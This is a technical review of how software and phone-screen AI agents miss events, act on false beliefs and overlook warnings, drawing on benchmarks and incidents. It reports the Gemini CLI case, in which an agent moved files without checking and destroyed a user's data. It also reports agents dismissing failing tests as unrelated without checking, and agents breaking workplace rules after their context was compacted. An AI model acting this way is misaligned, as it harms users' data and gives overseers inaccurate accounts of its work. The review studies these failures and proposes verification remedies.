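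With the sleep tool, the agents paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, so GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task, against 6 with wait_for. GPT-5.4 also tended to give up when using sleep. In several tasks it correctly reported that the event had not happened yet and then stopped watching. A driver who checks the mirror once, sees nothing, and pulls out a minute later makes much the same error. With wait_for, the agent stopped early less often but missed the event slightly more often.

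Maldaner and colleagues conclude that wait_for does about as well as sleep or better on task completion. That is true overall, but all three models did worse with wait_for on tasks that need action. The difference was small for GPT-4o (12% with wait_for, 14% with sleep) and larger for Qwen (24% with wait_for, 36% with sleep). The likely reason is that wait_for checks the page the agent is on, and an attachment in an unopened conversation doesn't change that page. Checking it once a second therefore still leaves p₁ at zero.

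Most events in SentinelBench also leave a lasting trace. An email stays in the inbox, so an agent that misses it on one look can find it on the next. Maldaner and colleagues say that future versions could include conditions that hold only briefly, such as a share price that dips below a limit and recovers. Those would be harder to catch with either tool, and the d/T calculation gives some idea of how much harder they would be with sleep.

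### Results that arrive in the middle of the work

Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, and keep working until the results come in. Those results are events too, and they may arrive late, twice, or after something has made them obsolete. In an example from *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), one subagent reports that all tests pass, and another then changes the code during clean-up. The first report was true, but it no longer applies to the current code, and no message flags this.

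Zeng and colleagues built 200 tasks around such events. A controlling program holds each result back until the main agent reaches a suitable point in its work, so that every agent faces a comparable situation. For each event, they specified what the agent must change, leave alone, avoid doing and check again, as well as the correct end state. The process and the end state each count for half of the score. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It still scored 83.3 out of 100 because the end state was right.

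Nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored between 19.2 and 45.1 overall. Stronger models might do better. Average scores were lowest for duplicate reports (8.6) and failed subagents (12.2). A duplicate needs no further response, much as a driver who recognises an empty bag in the road can drive on. Agents that rebuild finished work or repeat an action because the same message came twice are failing to classify the event, and a rule to respond to everything would make this worse.

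All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results came one at a time (26.0% on average) than when they came together at the end (29.7%). Sometimes the main agent finished before using a result it needed. If the run ends before the event arrives, the response scores zero, a failure at the first stage.

Zeng and colleagues prompted three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result. The agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while their calls to the model rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. Forgetting to reconsider was therefore probably not the main problem. An agent can reconsider after every result and still misjudge which work that result affects.

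Changes can also come between tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) presents ReScopeBench, in which an agent does a series of tasks in one environment and can reuse what it has learned. Just before some tasks, the researchers change part of the environment without telling the agent, though it could discover the change with its tools. The agent then needs some information that has changed and some that hasn't. Looking everything up again is safe but wasteful, and never looking leaves the agent with outdated information.

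Practice with events of this kind seems to help. Yang and colleagues collected 2,095 successful runs in which something changed partway through, and trained three small Qwen3.5 models on them. On CostBench, which changes the price and availability of tools during a task, the smallest model went from completing 3.00% of tasks to 70.34%. Some of that rise may come from learning to finish this type of task at all, rather than from adapting to change. The ToolMaze result is perhaps more informative. The largest of the three models, with 9 billion parameters, scored 32.28 after training, while Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 32.19 without this training.

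## When the agent's picture of its environment is wrong

A software agent can harmlessly miss an event if none of its later actions depend on it. Problems arise when its next action would make sense only if the environment were in a different state. For example, an agent that tests a program after a failed build is acting on the false belief that the build succeeded. "Belief" here means what would have to be true for the agent's actions to make sense, and implies nothing about what happens inside the model.

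### Four routes to a false belief

An agent's picture of its environment may be wrong because the agent never checked it. A programmer on the forum Hacker News described how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, mangled a file while editing it and then proposed to delete the file and rewrite it from memory. Its context no longer held enough of the original to do this. The agent could have found this out by comparing its context with the original before deleting anything.

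An observation may also be outdated, as when somebody else books a hotel room after the agent has checked it. Outdated observations are hard to test for because an old value can look exactly like a current one. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that do e-commerce work, lists outdated values among seven kinds of silent error but leaves them out of its tests, because an agent can't recognise a value as outdated without some evidence of when it was true.

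Sometimes the observation is current and correct, but the agent misreads it. It may mistake a small grey disk-full warning for a notice that the build has finished, or describe a button that isn't in the screenshot.

Finally, the agent may wrongly assume that its own action worked. Suppose it deletes a huge log file to make room for the build. On Linux, if a running program still has that file open, the space stays occupied until the program closes it. The delete command returns exit code zero and the file disappears from the folder listing, but the disk is as full as before. The agent can catch this by checking the free space instead of the listing.

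Only misreading is a failure at the stage of noticing or classifying something the agent received. In the other three routes, the agent has no current observation of the relevant fact.

### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files while using Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to a news report that Slashdot excerpted, Gupta was a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, not a developer, and was experimenting with "vibe coding", in which people have a model write and run code from plain-language requests. He asked Gemini CLI to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". His account, together with the commands that Hacker News readers quoted from it, gives roughly this order of events:

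1. Gemini CLI ran a command to create the new folder beside the one it was working in.
2. The command apparently failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
3. It ran a command to move everything into the new folder. That command moves only loose files, so the subfolders stayed behind.
4. It tried to move the subfolders one at a time.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. The agent searched several times without finding it either.
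6. Gemini's closing message told Gupta that his data was gone. It put the loss down to a folder command that had "likely failed silently" and to moves that it had wrongly taken as successful.

The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* adds that attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed too.

How the files disappeared is less certain. Gupta thought that because the folder didn't exist, Windows renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project", so each one overwrote the last and only one survived. He noted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written this analysis with the help of AI. Several Hacker News readers disputed it. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another pointed out that no leftover file of that name turned up. A third suspected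 that the agent's security restrictions, which confined it to the project folder, had interfered with commands that reached outside it. Nobody in the discussion settled the matter, and Gemini's own explanation doesn't either, since the word "likely" shows that it was a guess made after the event.

The best place for a check was between steps 1 and 3, where the agent could have listed the parent folder in one step. It would have found the new folder present or missing, or been denied access to the parent. A missing folder or a denial would have been reason enough not to move anything.

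The listing would not have helped if the folder did exist and the moves failed for some other reason. But if the agent had moved one file first and checked that it was at the destination before moving the rest, Gupta would have lost at most one file under any of the explanations. The agent could also have ended the destination with a backslash, which takes no extra step. A Hacker News reader showed that Windows then reports an error if the folder is missing, instead of treating the name as a new file name. Agents handle explicit errors much better than silent failures.

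### Traps on a phone screen

Gupta's files are one anecdote, and people don't post stories about agents that checked their work. To measure error rates, researchers have to cause the errors themselves. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced AnTrap, a benchmark of 236 tasks on simulated Android phones. They started from the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark, and wrote new ones. They ran each task normally and with ten types of trap that spring while the agent is working.

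For some traps, the researchers change what is on the phone, for example by sending it a pop-up. For others, they replace a screenshot with a false one, let the agent respond, and then remove the false screenshot from the history but keep the response, so the agent has to continue with its own mistaken statement on record. They also intercept actions, so that a tap lands in the wrong place, or take control for several steps. Each task can still be completed. Annotators checked that the tasks were solvable and the traps realistic. They approved 91% of them, and the researchers revised the rest.

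The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the 16 models and a human completed under each trap.

| Trap | What happens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal run | 74.2 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 94.1 |
| External interruption | A pop-up, alert or jump to another app | 64.8 | 61.9 | 55.1 | 94.1 |
| Visual obscuration | A display fault hides part of the screen | 66.1 | 68.6 | 53.8 | 92.4 |
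| Temporal conflict | The agent gets a false or outdated screenshot | 66.9 | 60.2 | 57.6 | – |
| Visual hallucination | The agent describes things that aren't there | 72.0 | 62.7 | 64.8 | – |
| Grounding error | A tap misses its target | 69.9 | 68.6 | – | 94.1 |
| Type mismatch | The wrong kind of action, such as a long press | 67.8 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 93.6 |
| Intent deviation | The action differs from the agent's plan | 69.5 | 66.1 | 61.9 | – |
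| State deadlock | The screen stops responding | 63.1 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 93.2 |
| Context disruption | A sudden jump to the home screen or another app | 63.1 | 61.4 | 52.5 | 92.8 |
| Loop | The run keeps returning to the same states | 61.9 | 62.3 | 51.7 | – |
| Average over traps | | 66.5 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 93.4 |

All 16 models scored 4 to 15 percentage points lower on average with traps. The human lost less than one point, so the traps themselves are not very difficult.

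Temporal conflict corresponds to a stale observation, and visual hallucination to a misread one. Misreading lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about two points and GPT-5.4's by half a point, which is within the noise for 236 tasks, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by ten. A single misreading may do little harm because the next screenshot is accurate and the model can correct itself. Stale screenshots lowered the three models' scores by 7 to 13 points, and freezing the screen, so that actions have no effect, lowered them by 9 to 15. AnTrap doesn't test agents that never look at the screen, because the agent receives a screenshot at every step.

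These figures may understate how often a trap makes a single run fail, because the scores are "Pass@3", which normally means a task counts as completed if any of three attempts succeeds.

Gan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, to train agents with and without traps. Practice with traps largely fixed problems that last a single step, such as pop-ups and misplaced taps, but it did not fix frozen screens or loops. To recognise a frozen screen, a model has to compare several screenshots and conclude that its last few actions did nothing. Gan and colleagues attribute much of the agents' general weakness to poor use of this kind of history.

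*D-GARA* (2025) had introduced interruptions into live Android tasks a year earlier. It judged success by the phone's final state and found a significant drop in the performance of the leading agents of the time. In *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), agents facing disturbances succeeded more than 91% of the time on tasks of fewer than five steps, but only about half the time on tasks of more than 15 steps. An agent with a constant error rate per step that completes 91% of four-step tasks would complete about 62% of twenty-step tasks, so accumulated errors may not explain the whole drop. Early mistakes probably also make later ones more likely, as they did in Gupta's case. Pop-ups and notifications lowered success by more than 20 points on average, about twice as much as black screens and freezes did. AnTrap's top models lost only about ten points to pop-ups, but the two studies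 used different tasks, models and scoring.

### Wrong values that look right

Tool results can also give an agent a false belief, even when it isn't reading a screen. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent tool errors, explains that a tool's output is accurate only if its inputs are accurate and the tool works correctly. A malformed input usually triggers an error message, but a well-formed input with the wrong content doesn't, so the agent has to infer the error from indirect signs.

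*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, concludes that silent failures are a property of the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool. The connecting software may drop a qualifier, such as the organism a result applies to. The agent might then report a finding about mice as one about people, even though the database answered correctly.

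*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice that a tool call has gone wrong. It tested six models in 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks, including file system, travel booking and share trading tasks. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter name, or returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value.

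The 58.8% is a little too high as a measure of detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If they raised unrelated complaints at the same rate when the value was wrong, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values. However, Kraishan counted an agent as noticing an error only if it said so in writing, so an agent that silently adjusted its plan counted as having missed it.

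Models that reason at length before acting noticed 9.3 points fewer of the faults than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. Taken individually, only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in noticing, and three pairs are too few to support a general rule. But the result gives no reason to expect that more reasoning makes an agent better at checking what it receives.

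Zhang and colleagues got lower rates of noticing with stronger models. They took 167 points in nine e-commerce workflows and prepared three versions of the history up to each point: one with the correct value, one with an obvious failure, and one with a plausible wrong value. In their running example, a user who watches local football is mislabeled "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned fan tokens. Ten models then continued from these histories, so each faced the same errors at the same points.

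| Model | Correct value | Obvious failure | Wrong value | Noticed the wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| Range over all ten | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of tasks completed. Wrong values roughly halved success, and no model noticed them much more than a third of the time. This is lower than Kraishan's 58.8% partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it also did something about it. By that measure, agents noticed even obvious failures only 47% to 59% of the time. The wrong value was also already in the history when the model took over, which may have made the model less likely to question it.

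Among the wrong values, agents noticed changed numbers most often (34% of the time) and categories that were too broad or too narrow least often (10%). A wrong category looks odd only when compared with the rest of the user's profile. Some errors don't matter. For example, if the rule is that viewers must watch for at least 60 seconds on average, it makes no difference whether the tool returns 64 or 77. But Zhang and colleagues judged that 87% of the errors in their study would have changed the outcome, such as which product to recommend.

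In Kraishan's trials, by contrast, wrong values hardly affected the final state of the environment. It matched the final state of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who scored the agent's answers, because a wrong value that an agent only reads mainly harms its answer. A wrong value damages files or records when the agent uses it to decide where to write or what to delete, as Gemini CLI did with a folder that apparently didn't exist.

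### Reading back after writing

The most direct remedy is to read the result back after each write. An agent that has saved a customer record opens it again, and an agent that has freed disk space checks how much is free. This normally takes one extra tool call per write, but on the command line the agent can often put the action and the check in one command and get both results in a single observation.

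Whether a check is worth its cost depends on what a missed failure would lead to. Let f be the probability that an action fails silently, L the number of steps it takes to repair the damage if nobody notices at the time, and c the cost of the check in steps. If the check always works, it saves steps on average when

f × L > c

With a failure rate of 1% and a check that takes one step, checking saves steps on average only if the repair would take more than 100 steps. Renaming a file in a project with a full version history rarely meets that condition, but deleting the only copy of a file always does, because no number of steps will bring it back. It therefore makes sense for the agent to check just before a step it can't undo, rather than after every action.

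An agent can also reduce L. In another Hacker News anecdote, Claude deleted a program's main source file when it meant to remove one unused function. It recovered the file with a single undo command because the user had told it to save a version after every command.

A read-back gives the agent a new observation, which an instruction to be careful does not. Kraishan told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. The instruction made the models examine the same text again, and a plausible wrong number looks just as plausible the second time. A short warning did help in *Tools Fail*, but Kraishan points out that the models there judged a single output on request, without a longer task to keep track of.

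Asking the tool again is more promising. Among the runs in which Zhang and colleagues' agents noticed a problem, those that called the original tool again succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the rest. Agents that call again may also be better in other ways, so the extra call probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Of the 87 runs in which calling again returned the correct value, 85 needed only one extra call.

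Zhang and colleagues also tried a "State Checker", an added step in which the agent considers whether to trust and whether to verify each tool result before using it. All three models tested noticed more errors and asked the tool again more often, with GLM-5.2 doing so at more than triple its previous rate. But final success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents obtained the right information and then didn't use it properly. One reconstructed the correct timestamps for a set of comments and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period the user had asked about and picked the wrong comment.

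Reading a value back doesn't catch an error if the same fault affects both readings. The RITE benchmark corrupted only the history, so asking again could always produce the right value. If a tool is wrong every time, or the connecting software always drops the same qualifier, both readings will be wrong in the same way. A read-back can also raise a false alarm, because some services take a few seconds to show a change. An agent that reads too early finds the old value, concludes that the write failed, and writes again, and the customer may receive two orders.

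### Comparing and predicting screens

An agent that works from screenshots can compare the screen before and after an action. It needs no extra tool call, because the next screenshot usually arrives anyway. Kang and colleagues reduce each screen to a list of elements, such as buttons and text boxes, with the type and position of each. If two screens have m and n elements, and k of them match, the similarity is

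S = 2k / (m + n)

and the change is 1 − S. Two screens with ten elements each, nine of which match, have a similarity of 0.9 and a change of 0.1. A click that leaves the change near zero probably did nothing.

The measure compares only the types and positions of elements, so it reports zero change when a click ticks a box or a price goes from £20 to £200. Comparing the actual pixels would catch both changes, but it would also react to a ticking clock or an advert. On a slow page, the agent may look before the screen has changed and click "Pay" again, which may pay twice. Waiting for the page to settle avoids this but adds a pause or another screenshot.

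PrecogUI, the system that Kang and colleagues built around this comparison, also predicts the next screen before acting. A model generates the likely list of elements after each candidate action, and the system checks that list with simple rules. It labels the predicted screen a pop-up if a large box covers several controls, and a blank screen if there are almost no controls. If the predicted screen barely differs from the current one, it treats the action as probably useless. It then picks the action with the largest predicted change among those without serious problems.

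After acting, the system compares the old and new screens and has a language model judge whether the action had the intended result. If the action failed and little changed, the system retries it in a different format, for example by giving the button's coordinates instead of its number. If a lot changed but the result is wrong, the system goes back and blocks immediate reuse of the action.

The prediction takes computing time but no steps in the app. With three candidate actions in three formats each, the system may have to generate nine predictions before a single tap. Checking the last outcome adds no separate step because the language model does it in its next turn. A retry takes one extra action, and going back takes at least one more.

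Kang and colleagues tested PrecogUI on 1,160 recorded tasks of 14 to 37 steps in 34 apps. Each task had one clean version and two disturbed versions. Under strong disturbances, PrecogUI beat the best rival system by 22.4 percentage points. Kang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and trained PrecogUI's prediction model partly on it, so independent tests may find a smaller advantage. On held-out screens, the model predicted 89.4% of element types correctly.

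The preference for large changes works better for navigation, where a successful tap usually opens a new page, than for other tasks. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can rank actions wrongly when the right one changes little, such as in confirmation dialogs, and they rely on the check after the action to catch these errors. If that check were also wrong after the agent ticked a box, the system might tap again and untick it. The system also can't undo actions such as sending an email, so it has to predict their results correctly the first time.

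### Visible change and reported success

When a reported success and the visible state disagree, the agent has to decide which to trust. Kraishan found that agents respond mainly to explicit error signals, which suggests that they accept success reports too readily. A rule to trust the visible state would correct for this. Under that rule, an exit code of zero from the command that deletes a log file shows only that the command ran, and the agent still has to check that free space has increased before it restarts the build.

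Such a rule adds almost no work for agents that get a screenshot after each action. On the command line it takes one extra read, like any read-back. Agents still have to decide what counts as visible, because many actions don't change the current screen. Changing a notification setting may have no visible effect until the next notification is due, so an agent that requires a visible change would repeat an action that had worked. Many web pages also show a change before the server has confirmed it. A message can appear in the list of sent messages and vanish a few seconds later when the server rejects it. Reloading the page before moving on shows the server's version but takes one more step.

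## Warnings and errors buried in long outputs

Some failures are silent, but often a tool prints a warning and the agent carries on anyway. In the disk-full case, the build tool might warn that the disk is 95% full several hundred lines before the build stops.

The agent can lose that line at different points. The program around the model may truncate the output, cutting the line before the model receives it. The line may reach the prompt but have no effect on the model's next action. Or the model may take the line into account for a while, until the program replaces the history with a summary that omits it. In terms of the four stages, truncation lowers p₁, the chance that an event reaches an observation, and inattention lowers p₂, the chance that the agent notices it. A bad summary can remove the line after both stages have succeeded.

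### Lines the model never receives

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long outputs also cost money every time the agent resends its history. Many programs therefore keep only part of a long output, such as the beginning and the end.

Suppose a build prints 200,000 characters and the program keeps the first 15,000 and the last 15,000. If a short warning is equally likely to be anywhere in the output, the chance of losing it is

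(200,000 − 30,000) / 200,000 = 85%

so p₁ is 0.15. Real messages don't fall at random, though. The error that stops a build usually comes near the end, where this rule keeps it. The earlier warning that explains the error is more likely to be in the middle.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured such losses in an agent that diagnoses faults from detailed recordings of Linux system activity. In 720 runs, the surrounding program truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. The results always listed their data in the same order, so truncation removed whatever came last. Among the truncated results, the earlier of two adjacent lists reached the model in 99.3% of calls and the later one in 4.7%. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of every 60 faults that appeared in the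 earlier list, but only 0 to 24 of every 60 that appeared in the later one.

The cut may not fully explain the wrong diagnoses. In a controlled experiment on smaller recordings, the agent named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, though the cut raised its median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. The faulty process was also the busiest one, so it came near the top of every table the agent computed. When a fault is quieter, what was cut may be the only way to find it. On a recording from a real deployment with such a fault, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs without the cut and in none of 5 with it. These are small numbers from one agent and one model, and Sehgal and colleagues leave open how much the cut itself reduces accuracy.

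How often truncation happens depends on the surrounding program. *TurnCost* (2026) found it in only 518 of 56,164 observations from coding agents with a high default limit of 100,000 characters, but 367 of the 600 runs included at least one case. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents). One keeps only the first 500 characters of tool output, and another deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three don't cut output at all, so the model has to sort through all of it.

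The agent may also cut the output itself, for example by running a build and requesting only the last 20 lines. According to *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026), agents suppress part of their tools' output, and the amount depends on the model.

Sometimes a tool cuts its results without any indication that it has done so. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose search tool returns at most 20 documents. One search matched 4,772 documents, but the output began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent had no access to the database or the tool's code, so it reviewed the 20 and moved on.

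### Lines the model receives and doesn't use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they come across. They put complete solutions to the agents' tasks where the agents would probably look. In two benchmarks the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working folder, and in the third it was a command described in the help text. The researchers measured how often agents saw the solution and how often they then opened, ran or requested it.

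| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it in some way |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing reported bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | 6% at most |

Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability "environmental curiosity", meaning that an agent recognises and investigates something relevant that it did not expect.

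Agents don't seem to have left the solutions alone because they suspected a trap. The researchers had another model read the agents' written reasoning after each sighting, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. Mostly the reasoning never mentioned the solution. Written reasoning can leave things out, so this isn't conclusive, but agents used the solution much more often when it was in the user's request. They could apparently use the information, but often didn't when they came across it while looking for something else. Agents usually encounter warnings in the middle of build logs the same way.

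The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used solutions it had seen 18% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 46% at its high one. Kraishan, however, found that reasoning models noticed fewer tool faults than their ordinary counterparts. The two results may be compatible, because Kraishan compared separate models and gave the reasoning ones a small thinking budget, while Engländer and colleagues changed the setting within one model. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool raised their success on tasks but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Three attempts to train models to use such solutions failed.

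Tests of long prompts suggest another reason why a warning or error may have no effect. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding one fact in a long text, a "needle in a haystack" design. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the fact had less in common. Similar but wrong statements also lowered accuracy, such as a college professor's best writing tip when the question asked for a classmate's. The fact's position made no notable difference, which is mildly reassuring about warnings in the middle of an untruncated log.

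Length may matter less than the presence of similar statements. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five small open models, which found a fact among neutral filler 97% to 100% of the time. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the fact, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Liu also measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input while producing the next word. The attention left on the fact explained up to 58% of the variation in the models' error, while text length explained at most 8%.

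*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reached a different conclusion. Its tests blocked two models from attending to the filler, and performance still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 tokens of it. Liu reproduced a similar drop on general-knowledge questions. But in the fact-finding test, blocking the filler lowered scores by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower them, so the blocking itself may cause some of the drop. For the narrower task of finding one line, Liu's explanation seems better supported, though only with small models.

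If so, build logs are close to the worst case. The line about the disk may sit among hundreds of other lines that also begin with "warning:", and even a few similar lines may be enough to draw attention away from it. In a test with 100 distracting documents, *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that making 10% of them hard to tell from the right one cut the attention on the right one by 76%. All these tests also ask the model a question that indicates roughly what to look for, whereas an agent reading a log may not be looking for a disk problem.

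Long histories can also make an agent stop too early. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models gave up on long searches, or gave uncertain wrong answers, well before filling their context windows.

### Lines that a summary leaves out

When the history gets too long, the surrounding program usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied it in long coding tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. Yet more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues' explanation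 is that agents can recover most of what a summary drops by rereading their files, but they can't recover a rule that existed only in the prompt. Presumably they also can't recover a warning that nobody saved to a file.

When compaction drops a rule, agents are more likely to break it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a workplace rule, such as not emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No agent broke the rule while it was in the prompt, but after one round of compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. For 81 of those runs, Chen had three other models judge whether the rule had survived. Agents broke it in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it hadn't. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs after its own summaries but in 53% after DeepSeek's.

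Telling a model to keep safety rules when it compresses its context doesn't reliably work. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 that instruction and found that 53% of the rules remained after one round of compression and 10% after five. These studies measured rules, not warnings, but a warning from 40 steps ago is also old text with no obvious bearing on the current step. Chen copied the rule back into the prompt after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. An agent could do the same with a warning if it recognised at the time that the warning would matter.

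The alternative is to hide old tool outputs and keep everything else. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. They replaced outputs more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. With Qwen3-Coder, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks with placeholders, 53.8% with summaries and 53.4% with the full history, and both methods roughly halved the cost of keeping the full history. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and extended thinking, it solved 40.4% with the full history, but only 36.4% with placeholders and 31.4% with summaries.

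A placeholder at least shows that an output existed, so the agent can run the command again. Warnings in the output disappear after ten turns unless the agent mentioned them in its written reasoning, which stays in full. *Slipstream* (2026) criticises this kind of rule because details that look incidental may become necessary later.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off in any task of picking out a few important items from many ordinary ones. For someone reading a long output, flagging an important line is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging an ordinary line is a false alarm. The threshold is how suspicious a line has to look before the reader flags it. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. A reader who flagged every line would never miss a warning, but every ordinary line would be a false alarm.

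Suppose a log has 2,000 lines, one of which matters. The reader has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, which sounds good. But 1% of the 1,999 ordinary lines is about 20 false flags, against an average of 0.9 true ones, so only about 4% of the flags matter. In general, if r is the share of lines that matter, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that matter = h × r / (h × r + f × (1 − r))

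A higher threshold can improve this share, but the reader then misses more important lines. The next table shows the same reader at different thresholds, assuming that the suspiciousness of ordinary and important lines follows two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False flags in the log | Share of flags that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 20 | 4% |
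| 0.1% | 70% | 2 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 0.2 | 70% |

The distance between the two curves, which psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"), stays the same from row to row. It equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Here d′ is 3.6. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell important lines from ordinary ones at all.

Agents do much worse than this imaginary reader. Kraishan's agents had a d′ of about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for plausible wrong values, calculated from how often they reported problems with and without an injected fault. Both figures are probably slight underestimates, because some fault-free trials contained genuine errors, such as failed logins. Many warnings arrive as ordinary output with an exit code of zero, so they lack the explicit error signal that agents mostly respond to.

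*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on extending software features over 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests checked each stage, but the agents saw only the results of tests they ran themselves. If one of an agent's own tests still fails at the end of a stage, that could indicate that the stage is faulty. By calculation from the published totals, agents ended with such a failure in about 15% of the stages that failed the hidden tests and 13% of those that passed, a d′ of about 0.1. One reason for the small difference may be that agents usually keep working until their tests pass, so the failures that remain are unusual.

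In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated or had been there before. It had run the same test on its starting code in only 23 of those stages, a check that would have shown whether the failure was already there. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests. But errors agents left behind often spread. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, agents never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

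### How routine warnings teach people to ignore them

If only 4% of flags matter, a developer who checks ten of them has about a two-in-three chance of finding none that matter. After a few logs like that, it is fairly reasonable to skip the warnings to save time. People who monitor automated systems treat frequent alarms in much the same way.

Programmers have long had this problem with static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. *SWIRL* (2025) gives the example of a developer, Alice, who faces many warnings about null pointers (references to data that isn't there). Most are of little interest and one is a real defect, but they look alike. She tries to write rules that group the unimportant ones, for instance by the part of the program they come from. Such a rule saves her time, but it would also hide a real defect in the same part of the program.

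*A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) counts a warning as not worth acting on if developers left it alone through several successive changes. The paper acknowledges that some developers may never have known about these warnings. A filter trained on such data may therefore learn to treat warnings as harmless when developers had simply not seen them.

An agent may pick up a similar habit within a single task. If its history includes 300 warnings about outdated functions, each followed by a successful build, most of the evidence in the prompt suggests that warnings can be ignored.

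### Making tool output harder to miss

The simplest remedy is to check the exit code, which is separate from the text and so can't be lost to truncation. However, most warnings leave it at zero, which signals success. The exit code can also mislead an agent that trims its own output. In the Bash shell, a pipeline (a chain of connected commands) returns the exit code of its last command by default. If the agent pipes a build's output to a command that shows the last 20 lines, it gets a zero even when the build has failed. Developers can change this default. Many compilers can also treat every warning as an error, which is practical for a project with no routine warnings but would stop every build in a project with hundreds of them.

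Structured errors give the severity, file, line and cause as separate fields, so a program can count and sort the errors before shortening the output. It should then remove whole records. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results, cutting at a fixed length garbled every result over the limit, while removing whole records garbled none.

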